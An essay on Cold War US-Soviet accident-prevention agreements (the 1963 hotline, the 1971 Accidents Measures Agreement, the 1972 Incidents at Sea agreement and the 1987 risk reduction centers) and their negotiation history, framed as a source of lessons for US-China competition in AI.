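# Cold War accident-prevention agreements that coexisted with arms racing, and what they suggest for AI

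## Rivals, arms races and war by accident

Between 1963 and 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed four accident-prevention agreements, which lower the risk of an unwanted war through communication, notice or rules of conduct but do not limit weapons. In 1963 they agreed to set up the hotline, a text link between Washington and Moscow. In 1971 each promised to tell the other at once about certain kinds of nuclear accident. In 1972 they accepted rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea, and in 1987 they agreed to open an office in each capital for sending and receiving notices. Both countries kept building weapons against each other throughout the period.

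### What the superpowers were competing over

The Cold War grew out of the settlement of the Second World War. The Soviet Union kept troops and obedient governments in eastern Europe, and the United States promised to defend western Europe through NATO, its alliance with Canada and a group of European states. Germany was divided between the two camps, and so was Berlin, although the city was deep inside the Soviet half. In October 1961 American and Soviet tanks faced each other there at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing between the sectors. Outside Europe the rivals backed opposite sides in Vietnam, and in October 1962 Soviet missiles in Cuba caused the worst crisis of the period.

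By then both sides had hydrogen bombs and were adding long-range missiles to their bombers of the 1950s. *The Nuclear Seduction*, a book on the arms race, argues that neither side could gain a usable superiority after about 1960, because a nuclear war would probably have wrecked both societies whatever the balance of forces. The date is open to dispute, since the American lead was still very large in the early 1960s. Either way, both governments kept building, because each feared that the other might one day destroy its forces in a first strike and wanted enough left to strike back.

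### Half an hour to decide

A bomber took hours to fly from one country to the other, and its commanders could call it back. An intercontinental missile took about half an hour, and nobody could recall it after launch, as NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit) points out. Warheads arriving that fast might destroy a country's missiles on the ground and the headquarters it needed to order a reply. So both sides built systems to detect an attack early, and made it possible to fire before the warheads arrived.

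Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, pieced together how the American early-warning system worked, mostly from unclassified studies of the 1980s and 1990s. Satellites detect the hot gas of a launch, and radars detect missiles in flight. When one kind of sensor picks something up, the operators hold a first conference to look for a harmless explanation. If the second kind of sensor confirms the signal, they hold a second conference to judge the threat. If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, they hold a third to brief the president and the secretary of defense, who must decide whether to launch before incoming warheads can wreck any coordinated reply. The two have at most half an hour to decide if the missile is intercontinental, and can have effectively no time if it comes from a submarine close to the coast.

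Leaders who wait for both satellites and radar to show an attack will believe fewer false alarms than leaders who need only one kind of sensor, but they will have less time to think. Barrett and colleagues assume that the two countries require both kinds of evidence in calm periods and only one in a crisis. They admit that outsiders cannot be sure of this, and suspect that military planners prefer to keep it unclear. If the assumption is right, a faulty signal is most dangerous in a crisis, because leaders need less evidence to believe it.

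Analysts disagree about whether a false alarm could lead to a launch in calm periods. Some models count only false alarms during a crisis, on the assumption that no leader would otherwise believe a surprise attack was under way. Barrett and colleagues consider both possibilities, but in their main case a false alarm could lead to a launch even in calm periods. An emergency communication line is the most useful agreement if false alarms are dangerous only in a crisis, but if they are dangerous in calm periods too, advance notice of routine missile tests is useful year-round.

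False alarms were already happening. Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War* quotes an April 1962 *New York Times* report of one on 24 November 1961, at the height of the Berlin crisis. For four minutes, officers of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, thought the country might be under nuclear attack because a key electronic system had failed at the headquarters that collected warning signals. The command alerted its bases around the world, and crews rushed planes loaded with hydrogen bombs on to the runways. Its commander did not alert the president because he correctly suspected a fault in the warning system, though he could not be sure.

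Washington could not have settled the matter quickly by asking Moscow. Messages between the two governments went through embassies and ordinary telegraph offices, and took hours to encode, deliver, decode and translate. A Soviet officer who noticed the bombers on the runways would have had no quicker way to find out what they were for. Announcing the hotline as president, Kennedy (1963) said, "This age of fast-moving events requires quick, dependable communications". According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet diplomats also spoke of accidental war, and in 1954 they were the first to propose specific safeguards against surprise attack.

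### Four ways into a war

In a deliberate attack, a government understands the situation and decides to strike. American planners had in mind the example of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

An accidental war starts from a technical fault, a false alarm or an unauthorized act, without any government having decided to attack. If the alarm of November 1961 had reached the president, and he had believed it and ordered a launch, the war would have been accidental in this sense, because he would have been responding to an attack that did not exist.

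An unauthorized war is an accidental war in which someone who controls a weapon uses it without orders, as when a missile crew fires on its own initiative. Researchers at UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, define unauthorized use more broadly. Their definition, quoted in Peczeli (2023), *How do non state entities taking actions in a crisis or conflict*, also covers lost and stolen weapons and crude devices held by non-state groups.

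Inadvertent war is the broadest term. It covers every war that neither side intended at the outset, including accidental wars and wars that two governments reach step by step through misreadings and local clashes. *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a RAND Corporation paper by Barrett, gives a hypothetical example. In fog, a Norwegian naval vessel strikes a Russian one in disputed Arctic waters. Both sides send more ships, warning shots turn into deadly ones, and fighting breaks out in Ukraine as well. NATO aircraft then bomb Russian command posts there. Russian leaders take this for an attempt to stop them using their nuclear weapons, and they regard such an attempt as grounds for a nuclear response. After the collision, people with the authority to give orders take the decisive steps, though nobody wants the result.

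Authors draw these distinctions differently. Barrett and colleagues use "inadvertent" only for a launch in reply to a false alarm and treat accidental launch separately. Wan (2019), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, sorts the possible uses of nuclear weapons into doctrinal, escalatory, unauthorized and accidental. The distinctions are much the same in substance, and they matter because the remedies differ. Locks and procedures guard against an unauthorized launch by a missile crew. A fast way for governments to question each other helps with false alarms, and rules of conduct help with collisions in fog. None of these is much use against a deliberate attack, and a government planning a surprise attack could even send a reassuring message as cover.

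Worry about accidental war may be misplaced. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, objects to the many theories in which a crisis spirals into a war that nobody decided on. The usual example is the First World War, but he points to modern research that traces it to deliberate choices. *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders in high-stakes crises often hold back. In 1962, for instance, American leaders did not retaliate when Soviet troops in Cuba shot down a US spy plane.

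These are good reasons to doubt that collisions between ships will by themselves drag two governments into war. They apply less to false alarms, in which someone does make a decision, but within minutes and on wrong information. No one faced that situation in 1914, so we can't learn much about it from that year. The rarity of accidental war is also little reassurance when a single failure could destroy both countries. Still, the sceptics' point limits what anyone can claim for the four agreements, because war might have been avoided without them.

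### Limiting weapons and preventing accidents

Arms limitation agreements cap or cut the number or kind of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed both an arms limitation agreement and an accident-prevention agreement at their Moscow summit in May 1972. The first froze the number of long-range missile launchers. The second, on incidents at sea, barred captains and pilots from practising mock attacks on each other but left the two fleets as large as before. Negotiators had "shoehorned" it into the summit, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

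People often use "arms control" for both agreements to prevent accidents and agreements to limit weapons, as Kennedy did when he called the hotline a practical step in "arms control and disarmament". Limiting weapons may also help prevent accidents, because smaller arsenals may mean fewer chances of an accidental launch. *The Nuclear Seduction* claims that cuts do little to make war less likely, but allows this one exception. Still, a government can want one kind of agreement and distrust the other. Opatowski (2026), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, collected a decade of official proposals for lowering nuclear risk and listed arms control and disarmament separately from hotlines, risk reduction centers and advance notice. She found that some states welcome risk reduction as an interim step, while others, among them Egypt, Iran and South Africa, have worried that it will distract from disarmament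 or replace it.

A confidence-building measure is a step that shows a rival that an action is not an attack. The standard example is telling the other side about a missile test before the missile flies in its direction. A notification is the message itself, in a set format, and it can report an incident that has just happened or an upcoming activity.

The four agreements required very different amounts of administration. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), each government chose the agencies that would run its end of the hotline. The American end is in the Pentagon's command center, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) set up no office and relied on a promise to consult. The navies administered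 the 1972 agreement themselves. According to FAS, they passed information on incidents through naval attachés, the officers who represent a navy at an embassy, and met once a year to review the record. The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) created permanent offices. The American center went to the State Department, while the Moscow one is in the defense ministry.

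| Agreement | Signed | Form | What it required | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 20 June 1963, Geneva | Memorandum of understanding with a technical annex | Keep the link working at all times and bring messages promptly to the head of government | Agencies chosen by each government |
| Accidents Measures Agreement | 30 September 1971, Washington | Agreement of unlimited duration | Maintain safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use; report dangerous nuclear incidents at once; give notice of missile launches toward the other country | No body of its own; urgent messages mainly by hotline |
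| Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) | 25 May 1972, Moscow | Agreement signed by the US Navy secretary and a Soviet admiral | Avoid collisions and mock attacks; keep a safe distance; give notice of dangerous activities | The two navies |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs) | 15 September 1987, Washington | Agreement of unlimited duration with two protocols | Open a center in each capital and send launch notifications through it | State Department in Washington; defense ministry in Moscow |

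### Why the agreements are a puzzle

Suppose a deal would bring one country a benefit worth three and its rival a benefit worth five. A government that cares about absolute gains, meaning what it gets itself, will sign. One that cares about relative gains, meaning what it gets compared with its rival, will refuse because it ends up two behind. Realist scholars of international relations expect states that may have to fight each other to care about relative gains, since the rival can turn its larger gain into weapons.

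The United States and the Soviet Union fitted that description better than any other two states. Even a modest accident-prevention agreement could help the other side. Its intelligence services could use advance notice of a missile test, for example, to know when to watch. The two still signed four such agreements in twenty-four years while continuing the arms race, which the relative-gains view would not predict.

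Fear of war was surely part of why the United States and the Soviet Union signed these agreements. The Naval History and Heritage Command, the US Navy's historical office, traces INCSEA and similar measures to a "cold-eyed assessment" on both sides that an unplanned clash between heavily armed ships could set off a world war. But both countries had nuclear weapons from 1949, and the first of the four agreements came only in 1963, so shared fear was not enough to produce one. Perhaps both governments accepted the agreements because they required so little, in which case the agreements may also have changed little. And if fear of war was strong enough to make the two countries negotiate, it is still unclear why it did so little to slow the building of the weapons they feared.

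The question has returned with AI because the United States and China are competing to build the most capable systems, yet agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for serious AI incidents. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, had already used Cold War thinking to ask whether military use of AI would make unintended escalation more likely.

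## The hotline, 1954 to 1967

### From surprise attack to a telephone line

The Soviet proposals of 1954 dealt with surprise attack. A conference of experts on the same subject met in Geneva in 1958 at Western initiative, but recessed without conclusive results. According to Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, the first attempt to set up a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders was also made in 1958, and it failed too.

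In March 1960 Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, revived the idea in an open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev. He asked for a telephone line that would stay open 24 hours a day, with interpreters standing by, to prevent an accidental war. His letter ended, "Must a world be lost for want of a telephone call?", according to the quotation website This Day in Quotes. Thousands of readers wrote in support. Kennedy, Nixon and Khrushchev all publicly endorsed the idea, according to *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers*, an Army War College paper (Thacher, 1990).

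Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist advising the Defense Department, was the hotline's main advocate inside the government. In 1961 he headed a committee on war by accident, miscalculation or surprise, and he was amazed to learn that the White House had no direct, secure way to reach the Kremlin. He won over the State Department's policy planners, but other officials there disliked the president talking to the Soviet leader without their knowledge. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks.

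Intelligence analysts also considered how the president could use such a line when it was unclear whether warning signs meant a Soviet attack. In the CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961), a draft for their director, they argued that asking Khrushchev whether he was attacking would be pointless, because his word would prove nothing. The president could instead respond without striking first, by telling Khrushchev what had aroused suspicion and announcing that American bombers were taking off as a precaution. If Khrushchev had ordered an attack, he might call it off while he still could. If he had not, he would probably see the bombers as a defensive move and put his own forces on alert.

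The analysts' other case was a missile or bomber that escaped control and headed for the rival's territory. They thought the rival would probably believe a warning, since a single weapon, announced in advance, would be an unlikely way to start a war.

They also saw weaknesses. The most serious was that a leader with a direct line might demand a clarification that the other did not want to give, and the exchange could then add to the danger. Governments in a crisis often keep their intentions vague to stop the opponent from pushing too far. Reassurance would also prove little, since an attacker would offer it too.

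Meanwhile the proposal had entered the disarmament talks, where it stalled. Kennedy's disarmament program of September 1961 included a commission to study the risks of war, among them "failure of communication". In April 1962 the United States proposed rapid communications between heads of government in a draft disarmament treaty it submitted to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a new negotiating body in Geneva. The Soviet draft of March had not addressed the risk of accidental war, but Soviet diplomats added a similar clause in July. Both governments now supported better communications on paper, but the Soviets would accept them only as part of their plan for general and complete disarmament, which had no prospect of success.

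Officials in Washington were considering direct communication between leaders before the treaty. In July 1962 the CIA was circulating a paper entitled *DOD-State Concept for Communication Between National Leaders* (1962), three months before the Cuban Missile Crisis, which is usually credited with prompting the hotline.

### October 1962: nearly twelve hours for one letter

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained mainly by letter, through slow embassy channels. In 1963 the *New York Times* called the decision to set up the hotline a direct result of the delays (reprinted in the history blog Dead Presidents Daily, 2007).

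The best-known delay affected Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, in which he first suggested that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode it, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a history on the website Electrospaces. Before they replied, a tougher message arrived, in which Khrushchev also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey.

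The delay hurt the bargaining. Kennedy lost the chance to accept Khrushchev's first terms before Khrushchev demanded more. When he then had two contradictory letters, he could not quickly ask which one stood, so he and his advisers had to guess at what was happening in Moscow and, as Miller describes it, made decisions on speculation. Khrushchev later announced the withdrawal of the missiles over public radio, which was faster than sending a message through an embassy but could not be used for private messages.

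Still, the letters contradicted each other because Khrushchev had changed his demands, and a faster link would have carried the second as promptly as the first. The confusion may even have been useful. Kennedy answered the first letter in public and dealt with Turkey in private, which would have been harder if Khrushchev had been waiting on the line for a direct reply. Miller argues more generally that speed and clarity can be unwelcome when haste is dangerous or when a leader needs some ambiguity to back down without losing face. The crisis is therefore good evidence that the two governments could not question each other in time, but weaker evidence that a hotline would have settled it sooner.

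### Taking the link out of the disarmament package

On 12 December 1962 the American delegation in Geneva submitted a working paper with several measures against accidental war, including a communications link between major capitals. Most importantly, the Americans offered the measures "either as a group or separately", so a government could now accept the link without agreeing to anything else.

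The Americans also defined the hotline's purpose loosely. They suggested reserving it for emergencies, such as a military crisis that directly threatened one of the two countries and moved too fast for normal consultation. They saw no need to list in advance every situation in which a leader might use it, so the delegates avoided an argument over definitions.

The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, accepted on 5 April 1963. Four days later he and his American counterpart, Charles Stelle, opened direct talks, according to an Associated Press report in the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest*. The conference had by then made no progress on a nuclear test ban, general disarmament or related smaller measures, and Tsarapkin called the agreement in principle on the hotline its only positive achievement in a year. Negotiators produced the final text in nineteen sessions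 between 6 May and 20 June.

The crisis had made the Soviets more willing to agree to a link, and that probably mattered most. But the two sides could not have agreed to it so quickly if it had still depended on a disarmament treaty.

### The memorandum and its annex

The main text of the *Memorandum of Understanding* has three short paragraphs. The two governments agree to set up a direct link "for use in time of emergency" as soon as technically feasible. Each must keep its own end working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its head of government. The text does not oblige leaders to use the link, answer messages or tell the truth in them.

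The duty to deliver messages promptly addressed a problem that the CIA analysts had noticed two years earlier. They doubted that Khrushchev, when away from the Kremlin, could communicate with it as well as the president could with the White House. A fast cable to Moscow would be of little use if the message then waited there.

The annex contains the engineering:

- **The main circuit.** A telegraph cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow and carried the leaders' messages. It was duplex, meaning that both ends could send at the same time.
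- **The second circuit.** A radiotelegraph link ran from Washington through Tangier, in Morocco, to Moscow. Operators used it to coordinate their work, and it took over the messages if the cable failed.
- **The terminals.** Each end had teleprinters, machines that type out text arriving by wire. The Soviet Union gave the United States four sets with Russian type, and the United States gave the Soviet Union four sets with English type, both free of charge.
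- **The languages.** Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English.
- **The encryption.** The United States sold the Soviet Union four sets of encoding equipment. Each country prepared the keying tapes for its own outgoing messages and passed them to the other country's embassy in its own capital, which sent them home to the terminal there.
- **The cost.** The United States paid for the cable from Washington to London, the Soviet Union paid for the stretch from Moscow to Helsinki, and they split the part in between.

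The encryption let two hostile governments share a secret channel without revealing anything useful about how they protected their other traffic, because it needed no clever cipher. According to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, the machines used one-time tape. The sender's machine combined each character of the message with a random character from a punched tape, and the receiver's machine reversed the step with an identical tape. If the tape is truly random, stays secret and is used only once, an eavesdropper who copies the signal learns nothing from it except its length. The embassies had to keep delivering new tape.

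The link opened on 30 August 1963. Its teleprinters ran at 66 words a minute, so a thousand-word letter took about 15 minutes to send. That was much faster than communication in October 1962, but still slow when a missile could arrive in 30 minutes. Thacher judged that in an emergency such as an accidental launch, the teleprinters could have sent little more than a message drafted in advance.

The cable was also easy to break. Newspapers reported that a Danish bulldozer driver cut it in April 1965 and that a manhole fire in Maryland knocked out a circuit the next month. Other reports blamed a Finnish farmer with a plough and a thief who took twenty feet of the cable without knowing what it was. These accidents were a nuisance in peacetime, but Schelling also wanted the leaders to be able to talk after a war had begun, so that they could stop it, and the original link depended on wires through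 four foreign capitals. The governments later moved the link to satellites under a 1971 agreement, but the strategist Desmond Ball wrote in 1991, in a passage that Miller quotes, that the designers of the satellite system had not built it to survive a war.

### Why the leaders typed

The planners chose text instead of the telephone Gorkin had asked for because they expected speech to cause misunderstandings. Thacher explains that adversaries find it hard enough to understand each other, and that a language barrier makes misunderstanding more likely. The popular image of a red telephone on the president's desk persists despite corrections.

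The language rule in the annex reduced that danger further. Each leader's words arrived exactly as he had approved them, and translators on the receiving side worked from the original, which they could recheck if a phrase seemed odd. Over a telephone, an interpreter would have had to translate a threat or a concession correctly on first hearing.

Typing also slowed the leaders down a little. A president could show a draft to his advisers before sending it, which should have eased the fears of State Department officials. Typing also made the line less suitable for the long, summit-like conversations that the CIA analysts expected Khrushchev to attempt. But a typed exchange has no tone of voice, so a leader had to judge from the words alone whether the other was bluffing.

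### Objections at home and among allies

Republicans attacked the hotline in their 1964 national platform. They complained that the Kennedy administration had sought accommodation with communism without adequate safeguards or "compensating gains for freedom", and that it had opened a line "first with a sworn enemy rather than with a proven friend". The first complaint is a relative-gains argument, and a link that served both sides equally could not satisfy it.

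The second complaint was weaker. In December 1963, a Labour member of parliament asked the British prime minister whether the line might be extended to Downing Street. According to Hansard (1963), the record of parliamentary debates, the prime minister replied that he already had effective direct communications with President Johnson. The United States had opened a special line to Moscow because ordinary communications with Moscow were so bad.

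When the British delegation hinted in April 1963 that it would like to join the talks, American officials were reluctant. They feared that if they let Britain in, France and other countries claiming great-power status would ask for the same, and the hot line would become a "hot network" and lose much of its value. The CIA analysts had already expected the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, and the French president, Charles de Gaulle, to suspect that Washington and Moscow would use the line to settle NATO matters between themselves. They had recommended consulting the allies first and presenting the link as an emergency standby for the military.

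Kennedy presented the hotline as a limited step, and the memorandum restricted it to emergencies. The annex was the best available answer to concerns about relative gains, since each side received the same number of teleprinters and paid for a comparable share of the route. It is hard to see how either side could have used the hotline to gain an advantage in the arms race. The allies' objection faded once they had their own lines. Britain signed an agreement with the Soviet Union for one in August 1967, and France also acquired a link to Moscow.

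### June 1967

By then the hotline had had its first real test. On the morning of 5 June 1967, war broke out between Israel, which the United States supported, and Arab states that the Soviet Union armed. Both governments worried that the states they backed would drag them into a war with each other.

The American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, wrote to the Soviet foreign minister in the early morning. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, then sent a message over the hotline, which arrived at 7:59 a.m. Washington time. The State Department's *Editorial Note* identifies it as the first substantive message since the link opened. Johnson answered at 8:57, according to the Johnson presidential library's notes on Kosygin's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM* (1967).

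The exchange started clumsily. Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador to Moscow, who helped draft the American messages, recalled that the Russians asked more than once when the president would be at the machine and wanted him there before they began. Nathaniel Davis of the White House staff recorded Thompson's account in a 1968 *Memorandum of Conversation*. But the American terminal was in the Pentagon. When Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, discovered this, he had the line extended to the White House, according to The Liberty Incident, a website that publishes many of the messages.

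The two leaders exchanged twenty messages in six days, and the early ones were polite. In his first reply, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson wrote that all great states had a duty to bring the fighting to a quick end, and that he was glad to learn Kosygin was using his influence to do so. The next day he objected to Soviet press and radio reports accusing the United States of taking part in the aggression. That evening he told Kosygin that the Security Council had unanimously called for a cease-fire. Johnson approved this message at 7:45 p.m., and the operators sent it 38 minutes later.

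The clearest case for the hotline came on 8 June, when Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship in the Mediterranean. Three of the twenty messages concerned the attack. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions* reproduces a transcript in which a government witness told senators the next day that Washington had at first thought Egypt was the likely attacker. The Americans were about to act to defend the ship, so they sent Moscow a message to pass on to Cairo. When they learned that Israel was responsible, they told the Soviets at once. In the witness's view, they had used the hotline "for the purpose for which it was invented".

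The American hotline message in 1967 about forces moving toward Egypt was close to the case that CIA analysts had described in 1961, in which one side explains a military movement before the other can misread it. Without it, Soviet commanders who saw the forces would have had to guess why they were moving. The State Department's official history credits the link with preventing a possible misunderstanding of American fleet movements. Nobody can show that the Soviets would have reacted badly without the message, but sending it took almost no effort.

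On 10 June the messages turned hostile. Israel was advancing on Syria's Golan Heights, and Kosygin complained that events had not borne out Johnson's assurances that Israel would halt. He threatened military action if the fighting did not stop within hours, and warned of "a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". According to the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, Moscow sent one of his messages that morning at 8:48, Washington received it at 8:52, a translator produced a first version at 9:00, and Johnson had it at 9:05. The process took 17 minutes, compared with nearly twelve hours for Khrushchev's letter of 1962.

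Johnson met his advisers in the White House Situation Room for three hours. Richard Helms, the CIA director, later recalled that for the first two hours people spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard in such a meeting, according to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*. McNamara summed up Kosygin's message as "if you want war, you will get war". Johnson decided he had to look tough and ordered the Sixth Fleet to move closer to the Syrian coast. Then the fighting died down, at least in part because the Israelis had taken the heights and were ready to stop.

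Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at this one moment, because it brought a threat to the president within minutes and he responded with warships. That probably overstates the hotline's role. Kosygin could have sent Johnson the same threat through his ambassador. The hotline removed the hours of delay in which the Israeli advance might have ended and made the threat irrelevant.

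Simon and Simon, in *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War*, are more sceptical about the hotline as a whole. They argue that Moscow gave it no special diplomatic significance and that it is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, particularly when regular diplomacy cannot keep up with it. The exchange over Syria fits their argument. Johnson could reassure Kosygin within minutes, but the value of his reassurance depended on what he knew about Israeli troops and what he could get Israel to do, and both his information and his influence moved more slowly than the messages. Thompson's recollection fits less well, since Moscow presumably thought the channel mattered if it insisted on having the president at the machine.

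The leaders also did not use the hotline until the fighting had started, although the war had been building up for weeks and there had been time to prevent it.

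## The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971

The 1963 memorandum gave the two leaders a way to reach each other but did not require them to send anything. The Accidents Measures Agreement, signed in Washington on 30 September 1971, required the two governments to notify each other of certain events. They negotiated it as part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which mainly aimed to limit missiles.

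### Two working groups

SALT opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969 and alternated between Helsinki and Vienna in sessions of several months. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, explain that progress was slow because the delegations disagreed about which weapons counted as strategic and the two arsenals were hard to compare. The Soviet Union was quickly adding long-range missiles, while the United States had stopped adding missiles but was preparing to put several warheads on each one. In *The SALT I negotiations*, an interview by the Boston public broadcaster WGBH, an apparently Soviet participant recalled that his side had barely researched the subject, which prolonged the early talks.

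Accidental war came up early in the Vienna round. On 30 April 1970 the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, proposed that the two countries agree on "organizational and technical measures", taken jointly and individually, to prevent accidental and unauthorized launches; on what to do if such a launch happened; and on measures to make it less likely that a "provocative attack" by a third country would start a war. A note to *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (Smith, 1970), a report to Nixon from the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, describes the proposal.

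His only concrete example was a geographic limit on the patrols of submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Such a limit might have given leaders more time to judge a warning, but it would also have kept American submarines away from their Soviet targets. The proposal concerned the weapons bargaining as much as accidents, and the final agreement contains nothing like it.

Smith replied on 12 May. Washington had first made his delegation reword the statement to avoid any "implication of possible establishment of joint systems" against accidental launches, according to an American government paper of December 1973 published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The Americans were willing to exchange information but did not want to run anything jointly with the Soviets.

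The delegations then set up two special working groups, one on how the governments would inform each other after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the hotline. According to the U.S. Department of State, they had settled the main issues by the summer of 1971, and the delegations sent two draft agreements to their governments.

The weapons talks were much further from agreement. In December 1970 Moscow had formally proposed an agreement on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads, leaving offensive missiles for later. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger insisted on dealing with both, because they saw the American ABM program as their best bargaining tool for limiting the Soviet missile build-up. Kissinger took the dispute to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in talks that he and Nixon hid even from the secretary of state and Smith. The two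 governments announced the outline of a deal on 20 May 1971, but had not settled many details, such as when a freeze on offensive missiles would begin and end. A year later they signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement, which contained the freeze.

The working groups had an easier job because they did not have to weigh one side's missiles against the other's, and neither government had to give up a weapon. Kissinger told Dobrynin in July 1970 that the technical means of notification should not present any undue problem. Domestic politics may have helped too. Garrity and Mahan note that the White House felt pressure to reach some kind of arms control settlement as opposition to the Vietnam War grew.

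For a time, though, the Soviets seem to have offered accident measures only as part of a larger deal. The White House record of the July conversation refers to an "accidental war part" of a partial accord that would also have limited ABM systems. When Dobrynin asked why they could not sign the accord, Kissinger answered that he would not separate defensive weapons from offensive ones. He did not object to the accident measures in principle. They could go ahead only after both sides stopped treating them as part of the ABM deal, much as the hotline had gone ahead once it no longer depended on general disarmament.

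### An attack by a third country

Semenov's third subject, which caused the main political trouble, was the risk that a third country would attack one superpower in a way that made the victim blame the other. The superpowers could guard against this by promising either to ask each other what had happened before they reacted or to act together against the culprit.

The Soviet delegation wanted some form of joint action. Semenov handed Smith a note at a concert in Vienna, and Kissinger told Dobrynin that it seemed almost to suggest "a form of alliance" against countries that had engaged in provocative acts. Dobrynin replied that the delegation had written the clause and that he had doubted it because people might read too much into it. He said Moscow would drop it if Washington objected, and that Moscow's political aim was to have an agreement on provocative attack, whatever its individual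 clauses.

Neither man named the country Moscow had in mind when they discussed the clause. China was the obvious candidate, since it had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and its troops had fought Soviet troops on their border in 1969. American officials thought of China too. The *Index* to the U.S. Department of State's documents on SALT lists three 1970 memoranda from the National Security Council staff under both China and provocative attacks, and one of them dealt with the concert note. In June 1970, Kissinger reported that the Soviets wanted a limited agreement that would allow ABM systems only for defense against third countries. Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside this, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

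All of this is evidence of how Americans read the Soviet proposal. No Soviet official in these records says that the clause on joint action was aimed at China. The limit on submarine patrols can't have been aimed at China, which had no nuclear missile submarines. China probably explains the joint-action clause, while the rest of the Soviet proposal dealt with dangers between the superpowers.

Kissinger resisted on political grounds, telling Dobrynin that the kind of cooperation the Soviets suggested would significantly change the postwar international order. He didn't reject the idea outright, but said that it was too important for SALT and that the governments should handle it at a higher level. He also used the opportunity to revive his own proposal for talks on fundamental issues. Dobrynin avoided the subject and offered to discuss the Middle East.

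By 1971 Washington had a stronger reason to reject a clause against provocative third countries. Nixon and Kissinger were secretly trying to open relations with Beijing, and Kissinger thought the United States could "whipsaw" the two communist powers against each other. The clause would have ruined that strategy. Nixon and Kissinger also discussed how to reassure the Chinese that SALT was not directed against them. The opening to China explains less about Washington's position in the summer of 1970, when the opening had hardly begun.

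The suspicion continued after the 1971 agreement. In 1973 the superpowers signed another, on the prevention of nuclear war, and Moscow then encouraged other governments to join it. Iklé warned Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that such Soviet initiatives "could be designed to isolate Peking".

The 1971 text mentions third countries only in its preamble, where the parties declare that the agreement is "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country". But it still covers the problem Semenov had raised. If a missile of unknown origin appeared on a radar screen, or an unidentified nuclear weapon exploded, the agreement would apply whoever was behind it, although Washington had removed any promise of joint action against those responsible.

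### The nine articles

In Article 1, each government promises to maintain and improve, as it considers necessary, its own "organizational and technical arrangements" against accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons. The phrase closely resembles one Semenov used in April 1970, but the article omits the joint measures he had wanted.

Article 2 requires each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owns the weapon must also do everything it can to make it harmless or destroy it before it causes damage. CIA analysts had considered a similar case in 1961.

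Article 3 requires each country to notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications. The duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The article would arguably have obliged Washington to inform Moscow during the false alarm of November 1961. Warning systems failed again in 1979 and 1980.

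Article 4 requires advance notice of planned missile launches that will extend beyond the launching country's territory in the direction of the other.

Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each side promises to act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely, and may share or request information when it thinks this would help avert war. Governments had always been free to ask such questions, but the agreement gave them a recognized basis for asking, which made it easier for a leader who received one to see it as routine.

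Under Article 6, urgent messages go mainly by hotline, and less urgent ones can go through embassies or any other channel. Article 7 provides for consultations, "as mutually agreed", on how the agreement is working and on amendments. Article 8 gives the agreement unlimited duration. Under Article 9, it entered into force on signature, so neither government had to wait for legislative approval.

### A missile test, step by step

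In the early 1970s, the Soviet Union commonly tested intercontinental missiles by firing them from Kazakhstan, then a Soviet republic, to Kamchatka, a peninsula on its Pacific coast. These missiles flew several thousand kilometers roughly toward Alaska, but Article 4 did not require any notice because they landed on Soviet soil.

Suppose the engineers want more range and aim at the Pacific well beyond Kamchatka. The missile will leave Soviet territory and, on any natural reading of the agreement, fly in the direction of the United States, so Moscow has to give notice. Because the launch is planned and nothing is urgent, the Soviet embassy can deliver the message.

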